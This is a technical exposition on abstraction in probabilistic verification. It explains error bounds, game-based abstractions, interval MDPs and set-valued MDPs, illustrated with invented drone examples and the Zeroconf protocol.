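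The bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ is the smallest that holds for every pair of similar states. Bian and Abate prove this with one state that never fails and another that fails with probability ε per step. After *k* steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly this amount. For a particular pair, the bound may still be far too pessimistic. It is calculated as if every mismatch pushed the outcome in the same direction, but real errors may cancel or affect only states that have no bearing on failure.

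Meeting a strict per-step limit takes a lot of computation when the states are continuous. In one of Bian and Abate's results, for models with smooth transition probabilities and a grid of cells, the cell width that guarantees an error of ε is proportional to ε. Reducing the guaranteed error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² this way requires cells a million times narrower in every dimension.

### Unlimited horizons and absorbing sets

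If failure at any time counts, the bound 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ tends to 1 as *T* grows, for every *e* above 0. The bound stays below 1 only if runs can settle in states from which they can never fail. Suppose that in each step the abstract system settles safely with probability *s* and fails spuriously with probability *e*. It then fails before settling with probability *e*/(*e* + *s*). With *s* = 0.01 and *e* = 10⁻⁶, this is about 10⁻⁴, which is *e* times the roughly 100 steps that a run takes to settle.

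Spork and colleagues state a general bound of this form, which they trace to earlier work in control theory. The error in the probability of ever failing is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run either fails or reaches a state from which it cannot fail. They show by example that the bound is tight. The bound holds only if no state that can still fail counts as similar to one that cannot. In another of their examples, which violates this condition, three states are similar to one another for any ε above 0, but their probabilities of eventually reaching the target are 0, 1/2 and 1.

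*Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) gives the exact condition for continuous states. A set of states is absorbing if a run that enters it stays there with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the safe set is compact (closed and bounded, if finitely many numbers describe a state) and that the next state's distribution varies continuously with the current state. Under these assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the safe set has no non-empty absorbing subset.

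An upper bound of 1 on failure probability can be tight. Consider a quantity that must stay within a fixed range while a Gaussian disturbance of constant strength hits it at every step. The disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so the quantity can leave the range from any point in it, and no subset of the range is absorbing. The system therefore fails eventually with probability 1. The bound has no slack, and refining the abstraction cannot lower it. To get an informative bound, the analyst has to consider the probability of failure within a limited time instead.

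Tkachev and Abate also study a system whose disturbance is proportional to the state's distance from zero, with the range from −1 to 1 as the safe set. Zero is absorbing because a run that starts there never moves. For some parameters, every run that starts elsewhere eventually leaves the range. For others, runs tend to move towards zero, and any run that starts strictly inside the range has a positive chance of never leaving.

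When an absorbing subset exists, Tkachev and Abate reduce the unlimited-time question to a finite-time one. They remove from the safe set a neighbourhood of that subset, small enough that a run inside it has at most a chosen probability ε of ever failing. The rest of the safe set has no absorbing subset, so for some number of steps *m*, the probability of remaining there for *m* steps is at most some ρ < 1 from every starting point. That probability is therefore at most ρ² for 2*m* steps, ρ³ for 3*m*, and so on. A calculation over enough steps then gives the failure probability to within any desired error, provided the analyst can find the absorbing subset and a suitable neighbourhood.

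An abstraction can easily destroy such a subset. Tkachev and Abate take a model that stays safe forever from some states and alter it so that, with probability δ in each step, it jumps to a random place that may lie outside the safe set. The one-step difference between the two models is proportional to δ, so it can be made arbitrarily small. But every state now has some chance of leaving the safe set at every step, so the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. A gridded abstraction can have the same effect if it assigns even a small probability to leaving an absorbing set, and it would then give a failure probability of 1 for a perfectly safe system.

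Absorbing sets are hard to find in continuous models. In a finite Markov chain, a search through the graph of possible moves finds them. For continuous models, Tkachev and Abate know of no general automatic procedure that computes them exactly, and they argue that any other method for the general problem must also determine whether an absorbing set exists. A later survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), still lists computing absorbing sets as an open problem. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the reduction to models with a controller. The closest counterpart of an absorbing set in finite models of this kind is the end component, but most of the convenient properties of end components are lost when the states are continuous.

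When a model's transition probabilities come only from interpolating measurements, a negligible change to them can remove every absorbing subset of the safe set, as Tkachev and Abate observe. Two models that fit the data equally well can then lead to opposite conclusions about whether the system will ever fail. It is therefore better to bound such a model's failure probability over a stated time.

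### Close estimates that are too low

A bound can be sound however loose it is, so an unsound estimate may be closer to the truth. Averaging gave the drone a figure well below its true maximum, but the error can also be very small. In the 100-step example, the average failure probability per step is (0.1 + 99 × 0.001)/100 = 0.00199, and using it in every step gives 1 − 0.99801¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181. The true probability is about 0.185, so this estimate is too low to be an upper bound, but it is off by less than 0.005, while the sound bound is off by more than 0.8. Averaging underestimates the failure probability whenever the steps differ, because the product of unequal survival probabilities is smaller than their mean raised to the number of steps.

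An estimate becomes a sound bound once we add a proven limit on its error. The proof must use a strong enough notion of similarity between states. Bian and Abate examine a weaker one from the literature, which compares only the probabilities of moving into whole clusters of linked states. A chain of states can link one that always fails to one that never does, with each state differing only slightly from the next. Two states that move to opposite ends of the chain then count as similar, although one is certain to fail within two steps and the other cannot.

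With their own, stronger notion, Bian and Abate estimate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three in a toy weather model. They divide humidity into 1,000 cells and represent each cell by one point. Their estimate is 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. This is too low to be an upper bound, because the exact probability is 0.3658, but adding 0.003 gives a sound bound of 0.3684, less than 1 per cent above the exact probability. If the event had a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the guaranteed error were the same, the sound bound would be about 0.003, which is about three thousand times the true probability.

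## Game-based abstraction, which separates the model's choices from the abstraction's

The merged drone has a three-way choice, but only the decision between landing at once and flying on after a fault comes from the original model. Merging added the rest, and an ordinary MDP lets a single adversary make both kinds of choice. In 2006, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proposed giving them to two different players (*Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*). Kattenbelt and colleagues later built an automatic refinement procedure on this idea.

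### Building the game

The abstraction is a stochastic two-player game, a model in which two players and chance take turns to move. Kattenbelt (2010), in *Automated Quantitative Software Verification*, a doctoral thesis, calls the players A, for abstraction, and C, for concrete. The analyst first partitions the concrete states into groups, as before. Each round of the game then has three moves:

1. Player A picks a concrete state from the current group.
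2. Player C picks one of the probability distributions available in that concrete state.
3. Chance picks the next group.

When the merged drone is in the air, player A picks either "flying normally" or "flying with a fault". If A picks "flying normally", player C has only one option, and the drone lands with probability 0.8 or stays in the air with probability 0.2. If A picks "flying with a fault", player C decides whether to land at once or fly on. If the drone stays in the air, player A picks again and may contradict the earlier pick. The game therefore still contains spurious behaviour, such as a drone that is faulty from take-off, but player A can no longer decide what a faulty drone does.

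The game is usually much smaller than the concrete model, because concrete states in the same group count as one option for player A if they offer the same choices once the probabilities are summed over each group. A program only has to store the groups and the distributions that leave them, as it would for an ordinary merged MDP, plus a record of which distributions belong together.

### The four bounds

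Once both players have fixed their strategies, only chance remains and the game has a single failure probability. Each player can try to maximize or minimize it, which gives four values. In the formulas, "sup" marks a player who maximizes and "inf" a player who minimizes.

| Bound | Player A | Player C | Formula | Merged drone | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the minimum | lowers | lowers | inf_A inf_C | 0 | 0.01 |
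| Upper bound on the minimum | raises | lowers | sup_A inf_C | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Lower bound on the maximum | lowers | raises | sup_C inf_A | 0 | 0.1 |
| Upper bound on the maximum | raises | raises | sup_A sup_C | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Player C makes the model's own choices, so it minimises the probability to find the minimum and maximises it to find the maximum. Player A makes the choices that arise because the abstraction omits detail. It minimises the probability to give a lower bound and maximises it to give an upper bound.

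The theorem of Kwiatkowska and colleagues says that these values bracket the true ones. If *p*(σ_A, σ_C) is the failure probability when the players use strategies σ_A and σ_C from a given group, every concrete state in that group satisfies

inf_A inf_C *p* ≤ true minimum ≤ sup_A inf_C *p*

sup_C inf_A *p* ≤ true maximum ≤ sup_A sup_C *p*

Value iteration computes all four values. For the upper bound on the drone's minimum, player A takes the larger of two values, the second of which player C has minimized: *x* = max(0.2*x*, min(0.05, 0.5)), so *x* = 0.05. For the lower bound on the maximum, the roles swap: *x* = min(0.2*x*, max(0.05, 0.5)). Value iteration starts at 0 and stays there, because player A can always pick normal flight. When both players maximize or both minimize, an ordinary MDP solver is enough. The other two values need a game solver, whose stopping rule needs as much care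 as any other solver's.

For the drone, the merged MDP gives a single range of 0 to 0.5 that covers both the minimum and the maximum failure probability. The game gives the minimum a separate range of 0 to 0.05. The game also lowers the upper bound on the minimum for the seven-state MDP mentioned earlier, from 1 to 0.5.

In an example from the 2006 paper, the true minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a target are 15/19 (about 0.79) and 18/19 (about 0.95). Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the game to obtain a range of 0.7 to 8/9 for the minimum and 8/9 to 1 for the maximum. The merged MDP gives only 0.7 to 1 for both.

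### Why the bounds hold

The two outer bounds, inf inf and sup sup, are sound by the same argument as for merged models, except that a concrete adversary now corresponds to a pair of strategies. Player A imitates the states of the concrete run, and player C imitates the adversary's choices. Together, the two players can therefore produce the true minimum and maximum. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006) give the full proof in a technical report with the same title as the 2006 paper.

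The inner bounds need a translation in the other direction, from the game to the concrete model. Any strategy for player C defines a concrete adversary that, in each concrete state, makes the choice player C would make from that state's options. Player A could produce the same failure probability by imitating the concrete run, so this probability is at most the highest value that player A can force against the strategy. The true minimum is therefore also at most that value. Since this holds for every strategy of player C, the minimum is at most inf_C sup_A *p*. In these games, inf_C sup_A equals sup_A inf_C, which gives the upper bound on the minimum. The same argument with the directions reversed gives the lower bound on the maximum. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove the theorem by treating the concrete model as a game in which every group has exactly one member.

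This translation also produces a controller. Player C's best strategy for the merged drone is to land at once after a fault. A real drone that does so crashes with probability 0.01, which is within the game's guaranteed upper bound of 0.05. The drone now meets the regulator's limit of 0.2, provided it follows this rule and can detect faults.

### What separation does for a safety bound

For a fixed partition, separating the players does not tighten the upper bound on the maximum failure probability. When both players maximize the probability, player A picks the worst member of the group and player C picks that member's worst option. Together they pick the worst option of any member, as the single adversary of the merged MDP does. With or without the game, the upper bound is 0.5 for the merged drone and 1 in the 2006 example. An analyst who faces an attacker, or who doesn't know how the system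 will make its choices, therefore gets the same upper bound from both abstractions.

What the game adds for such an analyst is a better lower bound on the maximum. To see its use, suppose a drone has a 0.2 probability of developing a fault, which can be of two kinds (the numbers are again invented):

| Fault | Probability | Crash if it lands at once | Crash if it flies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
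| Navigation | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The drone should land at once if it has an engine fault, but if it has a navigation fault it should keep flying until it has recovered its position, because it can't find a safe landing site without it. The abstraction merges the two faults but keeps normal flight separate.

| | Minimum failure probability | Maximum failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.008 | 0.09 |
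| Game | 0.004 to 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Merged MDP | 0.004 to 0.12 | 0.004 to 0.12 |

If the regulator's limit on the maximum is 0.15, both abstractions show that the drone meets it. If the limit is 0.05, neither upper bound is low enough. With the merged MDP, the analyst can't tell whether the drone is unsafe or the abstraction is too coarse, and might spend a long time refining it. The game's lower bound of 0.08 shows that some way of making the real choices gives a failure probability above the limit, so no refinement can help and the drone's behaviour has to change. If the limit is 0.1, it lies between the game's two bounds. The abstraction is too coarse to give an answer, and refining it is the right next step.

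Earlier tools had to reach such verdicts in other ways. Kattenbelt's thesis describes two that used merged MDPs. RAPTURE could show that a maximum exceeded its limit only once the abstraction was fine enough to reproduce the concrete probabilities exactly. PASS looked for a counterexample, which in a probabilistic model is a set of runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. This set may be very large or even infinite, as Kattenbelt and colleagues point out, and the search may then never end. A later version of PASS uses games and needs no counterexamples. Kattenbelt reports that it is generally faster, finds smaller abstractions and can handle minimum probabilities.

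The game also helps someone designing a controller. If the limit on failure probability is 0.05, the game shows that a suitable controller exists, because its upper bound on the minimum failure probability is 0.02. Player C's strategy specifies what that controller should do. The merged MDP's figure of 0.12 is too high to show that such a controller exists. An analyst who already had the right controller could build it into the concrete model and then merge the faults. That would also give 0.02, because the only choice left would be which fault the drone has. The game's advantage is that it finds the controller on the small model.

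Neither gain exists for a Markov chain, because Player C never has more than one option. The minimum therefore equals the maximum, and the game gives the same two numbers as the merged model.

### Results for a network protocol

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on Zeroconf, the address protocol mentioned earlier. A device joining a network picks a random address and sends four messages, two seconds apart, to check whether another device is using it. If it gets no reply, it starts using the address. Messages sometimes get lost, so two devices may end up with the same address.

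The concrete model records the exact address and the state of the channels to and from each existing device. The abstraction records only whether the address is free or taken, how many devices a message has not yet reached, and how much time has passed. Its size does not depend on the number of addresses, and each additional device adds only 24 or 48 states.

The paper gives bounds on the minimum probability of success. Subtracting them from 1 gives bounds on the maximum probability of failure, shown here per million attempts:

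| Existing devices | Addresses | Concrete states | Abstract states | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 26,121 | 737 | 0.16 | 21.3 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 32 | 432,185 | 881 | 0.51 | 31.0 | 145.8 |
| 4 | 64 | 50,377 | 737 | 0.07 | 9.8 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 64 | 838,905 | 881 | 0.16 | 12.8 | 62.2 |

The upper bound on failure is three to five times the true value, and the lower bound is about 60 to 140 times too low. The bounds look extremely tight when written as success probabilities, which are 0.99993760 and 0.99999984 in the first row. With a limit of 100 failures per million, the upper bound would certify every row except the second, where the true value is 31 per million. The lower bound in that row is 0.51 per million, so the current abstraction cannot establish a violation either.

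Most of the slack in the first row arises because the abstraction records only that an address is taken, not which device holds it. The technical report lists message loss rates for the four existing devices, which range from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. A newcomer that has picked a taken address keeps it only if all four of its messages go unanswered. For a loss rate of *l*, the probability of this is about (1 − (1 − *l*)²)⁴, because an answer requires both the message and the reply to get through. This probability averages 0.00015 over the four devices and is 0.00043 for the least reliable one. Chance determines whose address the newcomer picks in the concrete model, but player A can always pick the least reliable device in the abstraction, so the upper bound is about three times the true value.

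These results reflect the quality of the partition more than the value of separating the players. The only real choices in the concrete model concern timing, which doesn't affect whether the newcomer eventually gets a free address. The true minimum and maximum are therefore equal, and the whole gap comes from merging. The upper bound on failure is a sup sup value, which a merged MDP with the same partition would also give.

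### Letting the model's player move first

Wachter and Zhang's variant, the menu-based game, reverses the order of the first two moves. Player C picks an action by name, such as "land at once", from a menu of all the actions available in any state in the group. Player A then picks the concrete state in which the action takes place. If the action isn't available in that state, the game moves to an extra state from which it never reaches the target.

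The order makes no difference when the players want the same thing, so the upper bound on the maximum failure probability is unchanged. When they want different things, whoever moves second benefits from knowing the other's move. In the example with two faults, player C now has to choose an action before player A reveals the fault. Landing at once could mean a 0.6 probability of crashing, and flying on could mean 0.4. Player C therefore flies on, and the upper bound on the minimum rises from 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The lower bound on the maximum falls from 0.08 to 0.02.

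A controller that can't tell the two faults apart can still follow player C's strategy in the menu-based game, because that strategy depends only on the group. The looser bound of 0.08 therefore holds for such a controller, whereas the 0.02 from the original game requires one that can diagnose the fault. The strategy may still not be the best one for a controller that can't. Always flying on crashes the drone with probability 0.065, and always landing at once would reduce this to 0.033. The abstraction doesn't record that engine faults are more common, so its bound for always landing is 0.12, and player C flies on even though landing is safer.

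Menu-based games are attractive because they can be smaller. Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues (2014) explain in *MeGARA* that a group usually contains fewer distinct actions than distinct states, and that a menu-based game can have exponentially fewer transitions. They also report that the original order is provably the "best transformer", meaning that no other sound way of computing bounds from the same partition can be more precise at each step.

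*MeGARA* applies menus to Markov automata, which are MDPs with random waiting times. It keeps the original construction for states with a random waiting time, which have no action to name. Braitling and colleagues asked for bounds within 0.01 of each other on the maximum probability of reaching a set of states within a time limit. Where that probability was practically 1, a handful of abstract states was enough, and one model of a file system shrank from 16,156 states to 3. In the other cases, where the probability was between 0.29 and 0.99, the abstraction was only about two to seven times smaller than the concrete model, and the analysis often took longer. The paper omits the proof that its bounds are sound and describes it as similar to the earlier proofs.

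Katoen and Sher's *Modal Stochastic Games* shrinks the game differently, by combining some of player A's options. The original construction gives player A separate options for two concrete states whenever their choices differ. A modal game can combine these states and mark each choice as "required" if every combined state has it, or "possible" if at least one does. Player C may use every possible choice for an upper bound on the maximum, but only the required ones for a lower bound. If the combined states belong to the same group, the upper bound doesn't change, because the same choices remain available.

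The lower bound can become looser, however. In one of Katoen and Sher's examples, the original game places a maximum probability between 0.75 and 1. The modal game places it between 0.5 and 1, but has 10 states instead of 13. In the drone example, the two faults share no choice with the same probabilities, so combining them would leave player C with no required choices and this lower bound would drop to 0.

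### Programs and the origin of their choices

The same distinction arises in verifying programs. Kattenbelt's thesis analyses C programs to which an analyst has added special functions. For example, a call to `coin(9,10)` returns "true" with probability 0.9 and could replace a call to hardware that fails one time in ten. A call to `ndet(5)` returns any whole number from 0 to 4, with no probability attached. The meaning of such a program is an MDP in which each state combines a program location with variable values and has a set of possible distributions over the next state. Two 32-bit variables alone have 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the analysis needs an abstraction.

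In a merged abstraction, each abstract state again has one set of distributions. In a game, it has a set of sets, with one inner set for each option of player A. Suppose that one distribution leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.5:

| Who chooses | Set of sets | Merged set | Highest value | Lowest value that player C can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone | {{0.05, 0.5}} | {0.05, 0.5} | 0.5 | 0.05 |
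| An unrecorded detail | {{0.05}, {0.5}} | {0.05, 0.5} | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rows have the same merged set, which is enough to compute the highest value. A program semantics that keeps only one set of distributions can therefore support a sound worst-case bound. Kattenbelt cites work by Monniaux that uses this kind of semantics to obtain upper bounds on maximum probabilities for programs, but notes that the method doesn't indicate how precise the bounds are or provide an automatic way to improve them. The merged set is not enough to compute what a controller can guarantee, because it doesn't show whether a choice is the controller's or comes from detail missing from the abstraction.

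Keeping the sets of choices apart adds computation. Kattenbelt used games to analyse network programs of about 1,000 lines, but found that constructing the games often took a lot of computation. Non-probabilistic tools save time by computing the abstract transitions only approximately, but it was not clear how to do this for games. Kattenbelt's thesis develops an extended kind of game to address this.

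A set of sets separates the abstraction's choices from the program's, but it does not separate the program's choices from one another. An analyst may use `ndet` both for a decision that the controller will make and for a library function whose source code is missing. Player C then makes both choices. When player C minimizes the failure probability, the result assumes that the library function also behaves in the way that makes failure least likely, so the upper bound on the minimum is not a guarantee for the controller alone. To get that guarantee, the analyst has to give the library's choices to the player who maximizes the failure probability.

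## Interval abstractions and the information they lose

A merged MDP or a game has to store every distinct distribution that leaves a group. This is practical when a group contains a few kinds of state, but a group of positions or temperatures contains a continuum of states, each of which may have its own distribution. For each pair of groups, an interval abstraction stores only the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. Storage then doesn't depend on how many states a group contains, but the abstraction loses the information about which probabilities occur together.

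In an interval Markov chain, each transition has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single number. Jonsson and Larsen introduced these chains in 1991 as specifications for probabilistic processes. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) adds actions, each with its own intervals. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) require the lower limits for each state and action to add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, since otherwise no probability distribution would fit. After the controller picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution within the limits.

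IMDPs have served as abstractions from the start. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) defined them as sets of ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions, and proposed them to represent both uncertain parameters and the differences among merged states. Katoen and colleagues later used interval chains for three-valued abstraction, in which a check on the abstraction returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the first two answers also hold for the concrete model. If a regulator's limit on the failure probability is 0.2 and the abstraction gives bounds of 0 and 0.5, the answer is "unknown".

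### From merged states to limits

Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 1997, derive the limits from a partition of the concrete states. For an action and two groups *B* and *C*:

lower limit = the smallest, over the states *s* in *B*, of the total probability of moving from *s* into *C*

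upper limit = the largest, over the states *s* in *B*, of the same total

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flies in either gusts or icing. In one step it lands, develops a fault or crashes. If it develops a fault, it later crashes with probability 0.5.

| | Landed | Fault | Crashed | Overall crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Icing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
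| Limits after merging | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | |

The limits are sound because both rows lie within them, so the adversary can reproduce either row. Dean and colleagues control the width of the intervals by merging states only if these totals differ by at most a chosen ε.

### The worst-case step

In each round of value iteration, the solver has to find the distribution within the limits that gives the highest failure probability. It can do this by sorting:

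1. Sort the successors by their current failure values, with the worst first.
2. Give each successor its lower limit.
3. Add the remaining probability to the worst successor until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until nothing remains.

For the merged drone, the failure values are 1 for crashed, 0.5 for a fault and 0 for landed. The lower limits add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Adding 0.1 to crashing brings it to its upper limit. The other 0.1 goes to the fault, which rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and landing stays at 0.6. The upper bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

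Both concrete states have a crash probability of 0.2, and a merged MDP that kept the two rows would also give 0.2. The intervals give 0.25 because they let the adversary combine the crash probability of gusts with a fault probability higher than gusts ever have. If the regulator's limit is 0.2, the drone meets it in either kind of weather, but the interval abstraction can't show this.

Sorting the successors gives the true maximum failure probability over all distributions within the limits. If a worse successor is below its upper limit while a better one is above its lower limit, moving some probability from the better to the worse raises the failure probability. A distribution that reaches the maximum therefore has no such pair, and the procedure produces a distribution with this property.

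The solver could instead try every extreme distribution, meaning one that is not a mixture of others within the limits. Bahmani and colleagues point out that the number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially. With 21 successors that each have a lower limit of 1/42 and an upper limit of 3/42, there are 3,879,876 extreme distributions, but the solver only has to sort 21 numbers.

The right order depends on the failure values, which aren't known in advance. Dean and colleagues therefore sort by the current estimates, update the values and sort again in the next round. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the same algorithm for an adversary that minimises a reward. Reversing the order switches between the best and the worst case. For the merged drone, the reversed order puts 0.7 on landing, 0.3 on a fault and 0 on crashing, so the lower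 bound is 0.15.

With only two successors, the intervals lose no information about how the probabilities combine, because either probability determines the other. In the earlier example with engine and navigation faults, each action leads only to landing or crashing. The adversary moves after the controller picks an action, and the upper bound on the minimum is 0.08, as in the menu-based game.

A lower limit of 0 lets the adversary remove a transition. Suppose a drone circles above its landing site and lands in each step with a probability between 0 and 0.1. If failure means never landing, the upper bound is 1, because the adversary can pick 0 every time. With a lower limit of 0.001, the drone eventually lands with probability 1 and the bound is 0. Suilen and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition by requiring a positive lower limit for every transition that exists. Bahmani and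 colleagues call IMDPs with this property stable, and show that techniques for ordinary MDPs carry over to them more easily. Abstractions often lack this property. For example, merging gusts and icing produced a crash interval that starts at 0.

### A value fixed once or chosen at every step

An interval may describe a fixed probability whose exact value is unknown, or a probability that changes from visit to visit. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, call these the "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step" readings. In the once-and-for-all reading, the adversary picks a distribution for each state before the run starts and keeps it throughout. In the at-every-step reading, which was Jonsson and Larsen's original one, the adversary can pick a new distribution at every visit. Because it can also pick the same one every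 time, the at-every-step upper bound is never lower than the once-and-for-all bound.

It can be higher if there is a deadline. For example, suppose that in each step of normal operation, a machine fails with probability 0.1, switches to an emergency mode with probability *p* between 0 and 0.9, and otherwise continues as before. In emergency mode, it fails in the next step with probability 0.5 and is permanently safe if it doesn't.

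If *p* is fixed, the probability of failure within three steps is

0.271 + 0.67*p* − 0.4*p*²,

which is at most 0.552, at *p* ≈ 0.84. An adversary that can change *p* does better by using 0 in the first step and 0.9 in the second. The failure probability is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.595.

Emergency mode has only one chance to cause a failure, so the adversary delays it until just before the deadline. The difference grows with a ten-step deadline, where the maximum is 0.664 for a fixed *p* and 0.806 for a changing one. If the true *p* is constant, the bound is loose by this difference.

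Without a deadline, both readings give a failure probability of 1, because *p* = 0 keeps the machine in normal operation until it fails. Bart and colleagues prove that the two readings always agree on the minimum and maximum probability of ever reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with One Clock and Initialised Clock-Dependent Probabilities* (2020) treats the chain as an MDP in which the choices in each state are all the distributions within the limits. This view explains the agreement, because some adversary whose choice depends only on the current state attains the optimum in such an MDP, and it picks the same distribution at every visit.

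For an abstraction built from merged states, a bound from the once-and-for-all reading can be too low. Suppose the machine's normal operation consists of two states, "early" and "late". In the early state *p* is 0, so the machine moves to the late state unless it fails. In the late state *p* is 0.9. Merging the two produces exactly the intervals above. The concrete machine starts early and fails within three steps with probability 0.595, but a fixed *p* gives at most 0.552. The at-every-step reading is sound because it lets the adversary change *p* when the concrete machine moves from one state to the other. Dean and colleagues note in a footnote that the original MDP generally isn't one of the MDPs described by the intervals, but the bounds still apply to it.

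Much more slack can arise when several transitions depend on the same unknown value. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes a system with two states, A and B, where the next state is A with the same unknown probability λ from either state. Suppose the system starts in A and fails if it changes state in each of its first ten steps. For a fixed λ, the probability of this is (λ(1 − λ))⁵, which is at most (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. But the intervals treat λ in A and λ in B as separate unknowns, so an adversary can set λ to 0 in A and to 1 in B. The system then changes state at every step, and the bound is 1, even though the adversary uses the same value each time the system is in a given state.

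Solvers use independent choices because they can then update each state and action separately, sorting its successors without knowing what the adversary does elsewhere. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), for example, describes a software package that solves IMDPs by value iteration against such an adversary. If choices in different states depend on one another, picking the worst distribution for one state may rule out the worst one for another. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating even a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) likewise notes that restricting the adversary makes the results less conservative but the problems harder.

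### What separate limits leave out

The combination of gusts and icing was a small example of lost joint information. The same loss arises in a continuous system in Gracia and Lahijanian's six-region example, which gave a vacuous one-step bound earlier. The system moves in two dimensions under a random disturbance that is uniform between −1 and 1, and this range is divided into five equally likely cells. From region 1, each cell leads to one of two neighbouring regions, depending on the exact starting point and disturbance. The first cell leads to region 1 or 2, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6.

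The limits for a target region are sums of cell probabilities. The lower limit includes only cells that lead into the target from every starting point. No cell leads into the same region from every starting point, so every lower limit is 0. The upper limit includes all cells that lead into the target from at least one starting point, which gives 1/5 for regions 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others.

The adversary can therefore leave regions 5 and 6 empty, although the fifth cell always puts a total probability of 1/5 in them. The cell might miss either region, so each has a lower limit of 0. An IMDP can't record that the cell never misses both, and more accurate limits for each region would not add this information.

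### Limits on clusters of regions

Gracia and Lahijanian introduce multi-interval MDPs, which add limits on the total probability of a cluster of regions. They calculate these limits in the same way as the limits on single regions. The cluster of regions 5 and 6 has a lower limit of 1/5, from the fifth cell, and an upper limit of 2/5, because the fourth cell can also reach region 5. Because of the lower limit, the adversary can no longer give both regions zero probability.

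The choice of clusters affects which impossible distributions the abstraction excludes. The two-layer IMDP, an earlier kind of model, uses clusters that don't overlap, such as regions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. With these clusters, it still allows probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for regions 2, 3 and 6. The real system can't produce this distribution, because the fourth cell always leads to region 4 or 5. Multi-interval MDPs allow overlapping clusters, so each cell can have its own (regions 1 and 2, regions 2 and 3, and so on). The cluster of regions 4 and 5 then has a lower limit of 1/5, which excludes this distribution.

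Even these five clusters allow an impossible distribution, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for regions 1, 2, 3 and 5. The fourth and fifth cells have a combined probability of 0.4 and can lead only to regions 4, 5 and 6, but this distribution gives those regions just 0.2 in total. It satisfies the limits because the 0.2 on region 5 counts towards both the lower limit for regions 4 and 5 and the lower limit for regions 5 and 6. A limit on the cluster of regions 4, 5 and 6 would exclude it, but analysts have no general way of knowing which extra clusters to add.

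Overlapping clusters also make each update require more computation. The sorting algorithm assumes that each successor's probability has its own limits and that the only other constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1. With arbitrary clusters, the solver needs a linear program for every state and action in every round. Two-layer IMDPs avoid this because their simpler structure permits a specialised algorithm.

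### Fixed probabilities on clusters

Set-valued MDPs, which Trevizan and colleagues proposed for planning in 2007, avoid the double counting by keeping track of the cells. Gracia and Lahijanian adapt them to abstract continuous systems. The abstraction assigns each disturbance cell's exact probability to the cluster of regions the cell can lead to, and the adversary then chooses how to divide that probability among those regions. In the example, each of the five clusters receives exactly 1/5.

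For a given cell, the adversary does best by putting all of the probability on the worst region in its cluster. If *V*ₖ(*s′*) is the worst-case probability of failure from region *s′* within *k* steps, and a controller picks the action *a* to minimise it, the update is

*V*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = min over *a* of Σ over *c* of *P*(*c*) × max{*V*ₖ(*s′*) : *s′* in *q*(*s*, *a*, *c*)}.

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of disturbance cell *c*, and *q*(*s*, *a*, *c*) is the cluster of regions the system can reach from *s* under action *a* if the disturbance falls in *c*. Gracia and Lahijanian write the formula for the probability of success, so their controller maximises it and their adversary minimises it. If an attacker picks the actions, "min over *a*" becomes "max over *a*".

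Suppose the current failure values of regions 1 to 6 are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The worst values in the five clusters are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the new value for region 1 is their average, 0.42. Sorting with separate intervals assigns probability 0.2 to region 1 and 0.4 to each of regions 2 and 3, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The differences can be larger when some regions are certain failures and the rest are safe. These are the resulting upper bounds on failure in one step:

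| Failure regions | IMDP | Three separate clusters | Five overlapping clusters | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

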